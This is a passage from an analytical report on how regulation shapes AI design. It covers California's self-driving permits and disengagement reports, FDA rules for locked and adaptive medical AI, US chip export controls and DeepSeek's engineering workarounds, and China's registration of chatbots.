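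The evidence that California's rule made Tesla choose Level 2 is poor. Tesla sells Level 2 software across the country, including in states with much looser rules, and its engineer's account suggests that in 2021 it could not have offered anything above Level 2. The rule gave Tesla a reason to describe the system accurately to regulators, but it probably did not determine how the system worked.

Tesla has long had California's entry-level permit, which allows testing with a safety driver, but Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026) found that it had logged only 562 test miles in the state since 2016 and none since 2019. Waymo logged over 13 million test miles and obtained seven approvals before it could charge for driverless rides across San Francisco. Musk has blamed California's slow approval process, but Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor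 who has advised the DMV, said of Tesla that "regulators are ready, and they are not", according to Reuters. Tesla had not applied for a driverless permit by February 2026, and InsideEVs later reported that the DMV had still received no new application. Khalifeh's column of September 2026 lists California among the states with driverless Tesla taxis, which is hard to reconcile with these accounts.

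### Counting the times a human took over

The reports that Tesla avoided, and that Uber may have wanted to avoid, were mainly about "disengagements", when the safety driver took control because the technology failed or safety required it. From 2014, companies testing under a permit had to tell the DMV each year how many miles their cars had driven autonomously, and when and why disengagements had happened. Journalists used the figures to rank companies by miles per disengagement. The DMV warns against such comparisons in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

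The number of disengagements, when the driver takes over from the software, depends partly on the driver's judgement. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will look worse than one that tells them to wait, although its tests are safer. The number also depends on where the car drives, because some roads are much harder than others. Suppose a car needs help once per 1,000 miles downtown and once per 10,000 miles on the motorway. If it drives 50,000 miles on each, it has 55 disengagements, or one about every 1,800 miles. If it drives 10,000 miles downtown and 90,000 on the motorway, it has 19, or one about every 5,300 miles. The miles per disengagement nearly triple with the same software, but the company learns less from its tests. In 2020 Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the driverless taxi company Cruise, called it a myth that the figures showed whether a car was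 ready for commercial service.

The reports also left out private roads, other states, simulation, Level 2 systems and all driving under a commercial deployment permit. A company's most mature service could therefore drop out of the statistics when it began to matter to the public.

All this gave companies a motive to choose easy roads, but there is little evidence that they did so to improve their scores, and no one seems to have shown that the reports changed the engineering. The best evidence that companies avoided reporting comes from where they test. According to Electrek, Tesla says that it tests on private roads in California and in other states that don't have the same disclosure requirements. But a company may have other reasons to prefer a private track.

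### What California now asks for

On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules that abolish disengagement reports. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, describes the reports that replace them. Companies must report system failures, total miles, and each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. These duties and crash reporting continue after a company moves from testing to commercial service. During testing, companies must also report hard braking, defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

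These measures depend less on a safety driver's mood, but engineers can influence them more directly. A developer could tune its software to brake just below the reporting limit. Gentler braking might prevent some rear-end collisions, which made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, but it might also make the car stop too late. The definition of a stuck car could also affect design. The company has to report when a remote employee drives the car out of trouble, but apparently not when the employee only advises the software and it then drives on. This would favour systems that can act on advice over systems that hand over control. It is too early to know whether developers will respond in either way.

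The new rules also require much more testing. A company testing ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it can test without one, and another 50,000 before it can offer commercial service. Tesla objected to minimum mileages while the rules were in draft. Yet fifty cars driving 100 miles a day would finish the first stage in ten days, so the mileage alone is a weak explanation for why a company of Tesla's size has stayed away.

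More rules did follow, as Uber may have feared in 2016, but the original permit is not an obvious cause. Many of the additions respond to incidents on the road, such as driverless cars blocking emergency crews. The DMV also relaxed one major restriction by admitting heavy trucks for the first time. The fiercest opposition to that change came from outside the industry. The Teamsters union sued to have the new rules repealed, according to Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*. Days later, the DMV issued the first truck permits, to Aurora and Kodiak.

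### Design, label and place

Developers mostly responded to the permit requirement by changing where they tested or what they called their systems. Uber moved the same cars to Arizona. Tesla used one name for its system with customers and another with regulators until December 2025, when the DMV found that "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading terms in its marketing. The ruling did not concern the software itself.

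In August 2026 Nevada gave Tesla a permit to run up to 5,000 fully autonomous taxis around Las Vegas in the permit's first year, five times as many as Waymo, according to the Nevada Department of Business and Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). This suggests that Tesla objects to something specific to California's process, or simply that it was not ready earlier.

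Changes in design are harder to find. Tesla's Cybercab is a taxi without a steering wheel, but the ones that appeared in New York in 2026 had a wheel and a driver. City officials told Khalifeh that this made them Level 2, so Tesla needed no permit. Waymo, which did get one, had submitted 10 reports and met officials more than 20 times. The Cybercabs that needed no permit did have different hardware from those that would need one. But a supervised car needs controls for its supervisor, and Tesla may have fitted them for that reason alone.

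Cruise's technology moved from driverless taxis, which need a permit, to driver assistance, which does not, while most of the industry hopes to move the other way. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had concealed the dragging. General Motors, Cruise's owner, later gave up the taxi service and used the technology to improve driver assistance in private cars. This case is limited evidence of how small requirements affect technical choices, because losing a permit is far more serious than having to apply for one, and General Motors also avoided the cost of running a taxi company.

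California's inspection rule for limousines and other passenger carriers comes closer to being a small requirement with a direct effect on design. Vehicles must pass a 19-point inspection, which covers equipment such as windscreen wipers and rear-view mirrors. Amazon-owned Zoox built a taxi with no place for a driver and left out such equipment, so it had to request an exemption that a company using converted ordinary cars would not need. Zoox obtained the exemption, so in this instance the rule added paperwork but did not change the car's design. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposal by one of the state's utilities commissioners, would make such a request unnecessary.

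## US clearance of medical AI and the choice of fixed algorithms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compares most new medical devices with older ones and authorises each device as it is at the time of review. A company whose AI keeps changing afterwards may have to go back to the agency repeatedly, which it can avoid by selling a fixed product. Device law exists to keep unsafe or useless products away from patients, and people can support it without having a view on how AI should learn.

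### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most AI devices fall into the middle risk class and use the 510(k) route, in which the company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and tested performance to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. A device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate can go through De Novo classification, in which the FDA decides which controls that type of device needs. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

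Whether this counts as a small requirement depends on the route. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that the main cost of approval regulation is the experiments a company must run before the agency decides. The 510(k) route can be fairly light. UpDoc, a start-up whose app helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, applied on 29 September 2025 and was cleared 85 days later, according to the FDA's database. The consultancy Innolitics notes in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the submission contained no clinical testing. UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an older program that also calculated a patient's next insulin dose.

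The need for a predicate gives developers a reason to stay close to earlier designs. Innolitics advises companies that want to avoid the De Novo route to keep a structured, rule-based core and wrap the conversational AI around it. The firm sells such advice, so it may overstate its value, but the advice is direct evidence of what developers are told when they are choosing a design.

### Why continued learning fits badly

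A locked algorithm keeps the same parameters until its manufacturer releases a new version, while an adaptive one continues to learn from the data it processes in use.

An adaptive system continues to learn from new patients after the FDA clears it, so its parameters come to differ from those of the version the company tested. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a company with a 510(k) device needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. For lesser changes, the company only has to update its own records. The test is stricter after premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness normally requires a supplement.

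An adaptive system could make a significant change before anyone was able to submit it for review. Copies in different hospitals could also change in different ways, until the evidence in the original submission no longer applied to any of them.

The cost of new submissions matters even when people control each update. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a submission costs a company 5 and each quarterly retraining of the model is worth 3. Four updates a year would bring in 12 and cost 20, so the company won't make them. A single annual release with all the improvements might bring in only 8, because patients and customers get them later, but it would cost only 5. The company therefore sells a locked model and replaces it once a year. It also has a reason to prefer changes too small to count as significant.

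### Getting changes approved in advance

In an April 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed letting companies describe future changes to a device in their original application. The agency would review this "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022, so a change that follows an authorised plan needs neither a new 510(k) nor a supplement.

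The FDA issued draft guidance on plans for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found few differences between them, the most noticeable being that the final version covered all AI rather than only machine learning. The agency reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The plan still has three parts in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025):

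- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

A hypothetical classifier looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and finds 90% of them at clearance. Under its plan, the company will retrain the classifier twice a year on images from new hospitals, without changing its purpose. The protocol requires a test of each new version on 400 X-rays of collapsed lungs, as well as X-rays of healthy lungs, all from hospitals that supplied no training data. The new version must find at least 90% of the collapsed lungs overall and at least 85% on each make of scanner, without raising more false alarms than before.

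After the first retraining, the classifier finds 372 of the 400, or 93%, but only 41 of the 50 that came from one make of scanner, or 82%. The company can't release this version under the plan, although it is better on average. It adds training images from that make of scanner, retrains the classifier and tests it on new images. This time the classifier finds 45 of 50 and passes the other tests too, so the company can release it and tell users what has changed, without asking the FDA. To make the classifier detect pneumonia as well, the company would need a new submission, because the plan doesn't cover pneumonia.

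The details of the protocol also matter. With only 50 images, a classifier that really finds 88% of collapsed lungs on that scanner would still fail the 85% test about one time in four. The company can reduce that risk by collecting more images or by proposing a more lenient limit. The second option will often be cheaper, so the strictness of the test depends heavily on how closely the FDA reads the plan.

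The guidance covers models that update automatically as well as those that engineers retrain, so a plan can now include continuous learning. However, plans still work best for changes that a company can foresee. If researchers invent a better architecture two years after clearance, the plan probably won't cover it.

Rivals also face a limit on how far they can build on these updates. A company that uses a device with a plan as its predicate must compare its product with the version that the FDA originally reviewed. Otherwise, a chain of 510(k) clearances could depend on versions that the agency had never reviewed.

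### What the FDA has authorised

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries on 4 September 2026, about 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The list is incomplete because the FDA finds devices mainly by searching their authorisation summaries for AI terms.

*Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) analysed all 1,430 entries up to the end of 2025, of which 1,376 (96.2%) went through the 510(k) route. Each of these was cleared by comparison with an earlier device, but that device need not have used AI, so 96.2% is only an upper limit on the share cleared by comparison with an earlier AI device. An updated product that went through a new submission counts as a new entry, so the total partly reflects how often companies had to make new submissions for updates.

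Radiology's share of authorised medical AI devices rose from 35.7% in 1995–2015 to 85.5% in 2020–2022, then fell to 77.5% in 2023–2025. A predicate system could produce this concentration, because each cleared product makes the next similar one easier to clear. But radiology also had digital images and large labelled datasets early, and scanner makers could add AI to equipment they already sold. The odds of getting a device authorised outside radiology were about five times as high for start-ups as for large established companies, so the need for a predicate did not keep newcomers in radiology, the most crowded field.

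Few companies use change plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found 794 AI devices that the FDA had authorised from 2023 to 2025, and that 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan. Dabek and colleagues concluded that unidentified barriers were holding companies back. The final guidance came out only in December 2024, and some firms may have been waiting to see how others fared. Even so, if companies locked their models mainly because of the cost of new submissions, one would expect more of them to have used change plans. Either the plans are also expensive to prepare, or many companies do not want to make significant changes often. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, or how many of the 43 devices learn automatically.

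Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorised a device built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Singh, Bapna, Diab and colleagues (2025), in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found none involving such a model. UpDoc obtained clearance for its app later that year and bills it as the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". But in September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device.

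Both statements may be defensible, because UpDoc's language model has a narrow job. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, it handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor. The FDA's public documents don't mention a language model. They include a change plan, and Innolitics found that any change under it must preserve the fixed dosing logic.

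UpDoc is the clearest case of a locked component in a product that could have used something more flexible, but it is weaker evidence that the FDA caused the choice. Stanford researchers began a randomised trial of voice-based AI for insulin management in 2021, and in the company's patents a clinical algorithm also sets the dose. The designers may have expected the FDA to require this, or they may not have wanted a chatbot to make up insulin doses.

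### Reasons to lock a model anyway

Engineers have good reasons apart from regulation to avoid continuous learning in medicine. If a model learns from live patients, nobody can test each version before it affects someone, and faulty data could make the model worse without anyone noticing. Liability is another reason, since a company defending a decision in court will want to know exactly which version of the model made it. This concern could grow, because in October 2026 groups representing healthcare providers were lobbying the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

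Hospitals may prefer locked models too. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres do a lot of their own checking of AI tools. A hospital that has checked one version has a reason to keep it. But I would not infer that hospitals led developers to choose locked models, since hospitals could equally have come to prefer them after years in which they could buy nothing else.

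Commercial chatbots offer a rough comparison because they fall outside the FDA's authority. Giese (2026) notes in *Early Lessons on What It Takes* that their developers also release separate versions and retire the old ones. Developers evidently have reasons to use fixed versions even when no device regulator requires them. The FDA's rules therefore probably have more influence on how often and how much companies change a medical model than on whether it learns continuously.

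### Staying outside the definition of a device

Like Tesla with its Level 2 system, many developers have arranged their products to avoid the stricter rules. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including administrative tools, electronic patient records and programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle without addressing a disease. It also excludes some decision-support software, provided the health professional who receives its recommendations can independently review the basis for them.

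These exclusions favour particular designs. To qualify, a tool must advise doctors rather than patients and give its reasons in a form that a doctor can check. It also must not analyse medical images, a criterion listed in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. A language model that works from written notes is therefore more likely to avoid regulation than a classifier that reads scans.

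Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said companies were concentrating on uses such as administrative work until the FDA made its requirements clear, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". In 2024 Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give personalised wellness advice, and said that the feature needed no submission. Friedman's account is better evidence that regulation steers developers than how common locked models are, because she directly attributes companies' choice of products to uncertainty about the rules. However, it is one lawyer's impression, and administrative tools are also easier to build and sell, which could also explain the choice.

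On 6 January 2026 the FDA announced that it would ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health professional, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Developers previously had a reason to make such software list several options even when one was clearly best. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) reports similar leniency for some prediction software and an exemption for certain wearables that take measurements without piercing the skin.

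Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA's commissioner said the new policy aimed to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They found it unusual that the agency had not asked for public comment first. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* says the changes are not wholesale revisions. Software that still counts as a device faces the same rules as before, so the new policy makes it more valuable to stay outside the definition of a device.

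### Little open opposition

Medical AI companies have mostly not fought the FDA the way Uber fought California. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the goal of safe and effective products in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but warned that badly calibrated rules could discourage investment and asked the agency not to regulate software that isn't a medical device. UpDoc's chief executive praised the FDA's recent proposals, saying companies would otherwise face a patchwork of rules.

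Carpenter and Ezell suggest that a company with more products on the way shows this restraint partly because it will need the same regulator's approval again, which gives it a strong incentive to stay on good terms. In the rule of thumb for opposition, this raises L, what a company stands to lose by fighting. Companies can also avoid the rules legally by choosing a different product, so they have less to gain from fighting.

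### Generative AI and replaceable models

The proposals that UpDoc's chief executive praised are in a discussion paper that the FDA (2026) published on 18 August. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the paper contains 26 questions and is not yet even draft guidance. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. This change would make flexible systems cheaper to bring to market and would favour products that can monitor their own performance.

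A pilot scheme called TEMPO already works along these lines, letting companies sell devices without premarket authorisation while they collect data on patient outcomes. One participant, Limbic, offers therapy for depression through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Limbic's software checks each message from the patient, writes a tightly constrained prompt for a general-purpose language model, and checks the reply before the patient hears it. A clinician supervises, and the company can replace the language model in the middle.

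Giese describes a randomised study of this design with 227 volunteers, each of whom had one session with a human therapist, a language model alone, or the same model inside Limbic's software. Clinicians who didn't know which was which rated the models inside Limbic's software 4.5 on average on a standard scale of therapists' competence, and the models alone 3.2. Limbic tried four language models, and their scores varied less inside its software than outside it. The study measured the quality of single sessions, not whether patients recovered.

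Evidence like this could support a change plan, because it suggests that the company can swap models without making the therapy worse. But Giese points out that the same controls may prevent the product from benefiting when language models improve. Limbic had strong safety reasons to constrain a therapy chatbot, so it is hard to say how much the FDA influenced the design.

Device makers such as Limbic also depend on language models that other companies can change or withdraw. The FDA has proposed letting the developers of those models voluntarily give it confidential information about them. This arrangement resembles the supply chain in the model by Laufer and colleagues, with legal duties for the specialist but none for the general-purpose developer. The FDA would learn more about the underlying model from a voluntary file, but the developer would not have to make that model any safer.

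## US chip export licences and the design of Chinese models

In October 2022, the United States began requiring licences to export its best AI chips to China and planned to refuse most applications. This left Chinese AI developers with fewer options than a medical software company, which can often choose a different product if it finds the FDA's rules too burdensome. The licensing rule was a costly restriction with a military purpose rather than a small requirement. It shows how much a licensing rule can affect the design of AI models, and a cheap test or report would presumably affect it much less.

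The restriction applied to chip sellers, above all Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market. It placed no duties on model developers, so it could affect their designs only through the hardware they could get.

### The 2022 thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, gave national security and foreign policy as its reasons for the rule. BIS (2022) named weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses as possible uses of advanced computing. The new entry for chips applied only to China, and licence applications faced a "presumption of denial", with a narrow exception, according to ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

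A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions at once, as Del Sozzo and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, adding both directions together. It also had to have a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800, where

TPP = 2 × MAC × b

MAC is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, and b is the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip that performs 150 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. If it works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, it scores the same.

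Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by designing chips that failed one. It made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market from essentially the same chips as its A100 and H100, but with slower links. The H800's links run at 400 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100. Nvidia also reduced the H800's performance on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations use but AI training rarely needs. The rule's effect on these chips is unusually clear, because Nvidia had no other obvious reason to slow the links.

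### From the H800 to the H20 and H200

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on links and added one on performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. The agency wanted to catch chips that fell below the first thresholds but were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as Export Compliance Daily quotes it. A chip now came under the controls if it had any of the following:

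- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The A800 and H800 now exceeded the new limits. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below two of those limits. Nvidia gave it fast links between chips again, because the rule no longer restricted them, and reduced its calculation speed instead. The rule change thus shifted the weak point of the chips sold to China from their links to their calculation speed.

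In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China. The company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders. The government relented that summer, and in December it agreed to let approved customers buy the much faster H200 in return for 25% of the sales. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the total processing performance of the best chip Nvidia could export under the 2025 rules. With the H200, the ratio fell to 3.54, the same as under the 2022 rule.

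Few H200s reached China, this time largely because of Beijing. Deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first ones went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter but had stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, had withheld approval for large imports, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026).

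A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide such companies with a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Data centres that operate as one are counted together, and the law firm advises operators to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers. This could favour training methods that need little communication between sites, though it is too early to see any effect. The rule also removed an unused control on model weights, but the government had already applied its general export powers to an American developer's models in June, according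 to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

### How DeepSeek worked with slower links

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models as open weights, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the training time as 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if every chip ran continuously. The widely repeated cost of 5.576 million dollars is based on a rent of 2 dollars per chip-hour and excludes earlier research and experiments.

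V3 is a mixture of experts, a model that uses only a few of its many sub-networks ("experts") for each token (a word or piece of a word). It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. In most layers, a token goes to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. The 256 experts are spread over 64 chips in 8 machines, so in each of these layers the chips must send data about each token to its experts and collect the results.

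*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) explains how DeepSeek's engineers designed the model around Nvidia's H800 chip. It says that Nvidia slowed the chip's links "for regulatory compliance" and connects several design choices to the resulting hardware.

The export rules are most directly connected to DeepSeek's decision to avoid tensor parallelism during training. Many developers use this technique, which splits a single calculation among several chips that then combine their partial results. It requires very fast links inside a machine and was inefficient on the H800, so DeepSeek saved memory in other ways to make the model fit without it.

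DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four machines. Data moves between chips in the same machine at about 160 GB/s in practice, but between machines at only 40 to 50 GB/s. Without the limit, a token's eight experts could be on eight different machines, and a chip would have to send the data over the slower network eight times. The software adds the scores of the token's two best-matching experts on each machine, keeps the four machines with the highest totals, and picks the best eight experts from those machines. The sending chip transmits the data once to each machine, where the faster internal links distribute it. This at least halves the traffic between machines in the worst case, but sometimes excludes an expert that would have suited the token better.

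Even so, the chips training V3 would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. If each task took one second and the chips did them in turn, a training step would take two seconds. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that works on two batches of data at once, so the chips calculate for one while they transfer data for the other. The step then takes little more than one second, but 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip handle communication and can't be used for calculation.

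Finally, DeepSeek did most of the calculation with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which can double the speed and saves memory. It also halves the data that chips send to the experts. Results come back in 16 bits to preserve accuracy, so a round trip uses a quarter less data. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values, and one unusually large value can ruin the precision of all those that share its scale. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of values its own scale, so that a large value affects only its own group. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

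### What the slower links explain

The evidence that the export rule affected DeepSeek's design is strong for its use of tensor parallelism, because its engineers give the slow internal links as their reason. The evidence is weaker for the limit of four machines per token. That limit reduces traffic on the network between machines, whereas the rule led Nvidia to slow the links inside each machine. An H800's internal links are four times as fast as its network connection (200 GB/s against 50 GB/s in one direction). With the H100's full-speed links, the ratio would have been nine to one, giving DeepSeek an even better reason to keep traffic inside the machines. It might well have introduced the same limit with unrestricted chips.

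DualPipe mostly hides traffic between machines too, and the V3 report says it saves time even when there is little communication. Eight-bit numbers make calculation faster on an H100 as well, and Nvidia's software had supported training with them for some time before V3.

Much of the underlying research is also older than the controls, so the controls did not prompt it. The V3 report cites work on mixtures of experts from 2017 and 2021, and on training with low-precision numbers from 2017 and 2019. DeepSeek did the difficult work of adapting these ideas to a very large model.

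DeepSeek also had a financial reason to economise. Zhao and colleagues present V3 as a way for small teams to compete with companies that own tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A start-up in California with 2,048 H100s would have had much the same motive, though export controls would not have restricted it.

Some Western companies made similar choices even though they had no trouble buying chips. Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a mixture of experts trained partly with 8-bit numbers. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the American chipmaker AMD, cites three generations of DeepSeek's models and work on keeping communication from delaying calculation, though a citation is only weak evidence of influence. These choices suggest that the methods are worth using on unrestricted hardware. They do not show that DeepSeek would have done the same without the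 controls, because the Western companies could have been copying it.

DeepSeek kept some of these design choices in its next major model and dropped others, which helps to separate lasting improvements from temporary workarounds. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company removed the limit on machines per token and reorganised how it divides the work among chips. The company kept and refined the overlap of communication and calculation, which made the model run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use as strong versions without the overlap. The engineers tested this on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

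They also worked out how fast the links need to be. Let h be the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, and d the width of an expert. Sending a token to one expert and back takes 3h bytes of traffic, and the expert performs 6hd operations on it. If a chip performs C operations a second and its links carry B bytes a second, it can hide all the communication behind calculation when

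C/B ≤ 6hd/3h = 2d

For the larger V4 model, 2d is 6,144, so a chip that performs 614 trillion operations a second needs links of only 100 GB/s. Faster links bring diminishing returns. For this part of the work, a limit on link speed like the one in 2022 would now slow DeepSeek less than a limit on calculation speed.

### Whether the controls spurred innovation

Some researchers conclude that the controls backfired. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that limits on hardware forced Chinese developers to pioneer efficient methods, and cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies which found that those affected spent more on research and filed more patents. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) also links the limits to innovation. It adds that tighter limits may have increased the value of models that people can run and adapt locally, so the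 controls could have encouraged developers to release open weights as well as design efficient models.

The study of semiconductor companies provides limited evidence about AI models. Its sample is small and consists of firms that make or sell chips. Also, a company that loses its suppliers may have to spend more on research just to replace what it used to buy.

However, DeepSeek's engineers say that regulation limited the size of their network. The type they built for V3 can connect up to 16,384 chips, but they installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". They do not say which regulations they mean, though export controls are the most likely. DeepSeek would have had to become eight times as efficient to make up for the difference in chips, and none of the savings described above comes close to that. But the company may never have planned to buy 16,384 chips, and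 a smaller shortfall would have been easier to make up.

In 2026 DeepSeek estimated that V4's reasoning was about 3 to 6 months behind the best in the world. Critics of the controls can point out how small that gap is after more than three years, and supporters can reply that without the controls there might be none. The gap can't settle the argument, because it also depends on talent, money and data, and on how many restricted chips Chinese developers managed to use anyway. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, but the outlet is small and does not explain what the signs are. If the claim is right, some of what looks like ingenuity in working with limited chips was partly the result of evading the controls.

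Del Sozzo and colleagues expect the controls to make computing power scarcer and more expensive in the short term, but doubt that the gap will last. Britain once restricted exports of textile machinery, and the technology still spread to the United States and continental Europe. But they estimate that the production capacity of Chinese companies like Huawei was only 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% by 2027. Buying H200s could therefore noticeably increase China's ability to build advanced models.

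The two sides are partly answering different questions, because a shortage of chips can make researchers work harder on efficiency and still leave them with worse models than they would have built with more chips. The evidence suggests that the controls did both, with a modest effect on methods and a larger one on scale. Efficiency is also a poor long-term advantage for a company like DeepSeek, because it publishes its methods and a rival with ten times as many chips can use them.

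### Nvidia's lobbying and its customers' adaptation

Nvidia fought the export controls, while its Chinese customers mostly worked around them. The controls cost Nvidia billions of dollars, so even an expensive campaign with a modest chance of success was worthwhile. Chinese developers also lost a great deal, but they had almost no influence in Washington, so their money was better spent on engineering.

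Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that conceding the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States. AsiaOne reports that the government relaxed its policy on the H200 in January after he had lobbied for months. Three people told The Information that the head of BIS then pressed staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). But the lobbying could not make Beijing accept the chips, and Nvidia's political position soon weakened. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Huang resigned after scrutiny of ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The rule on rented chips followed within a week.

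Nvidia's customers adapted their software and looked for other hardware. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes running DeepSeek's models on a large Huawei system, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers further training of the V4 models on Huawei chips. Others rented Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, which required no change to their models.

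## China's tests and registration before public release

Chinese developers also face domestic rules that apply to the models themselves. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to assess its safety and register the chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Many of the questions in the safety tests are political, and the tests cost little compared with training a large model.

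### Who has to file, and why

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English from AGORA, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Offering a model through a programming interface (API) counts as a service. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define that phrase, but a general-purpose chatbot would be hard to exclude.

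Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prevent content that incites subversion, promotes separatism or harms the nation's image. They must also respect privacy and intellectual property and prevent discrimination. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the Measures as an extension of China's existing censorship, in which the government makes companies responsible for removing content and punishes those that fail to do so. The purpose therefore doesn't depend on any view of how AI should work, although many people would reject it, as they would not reject road safety.

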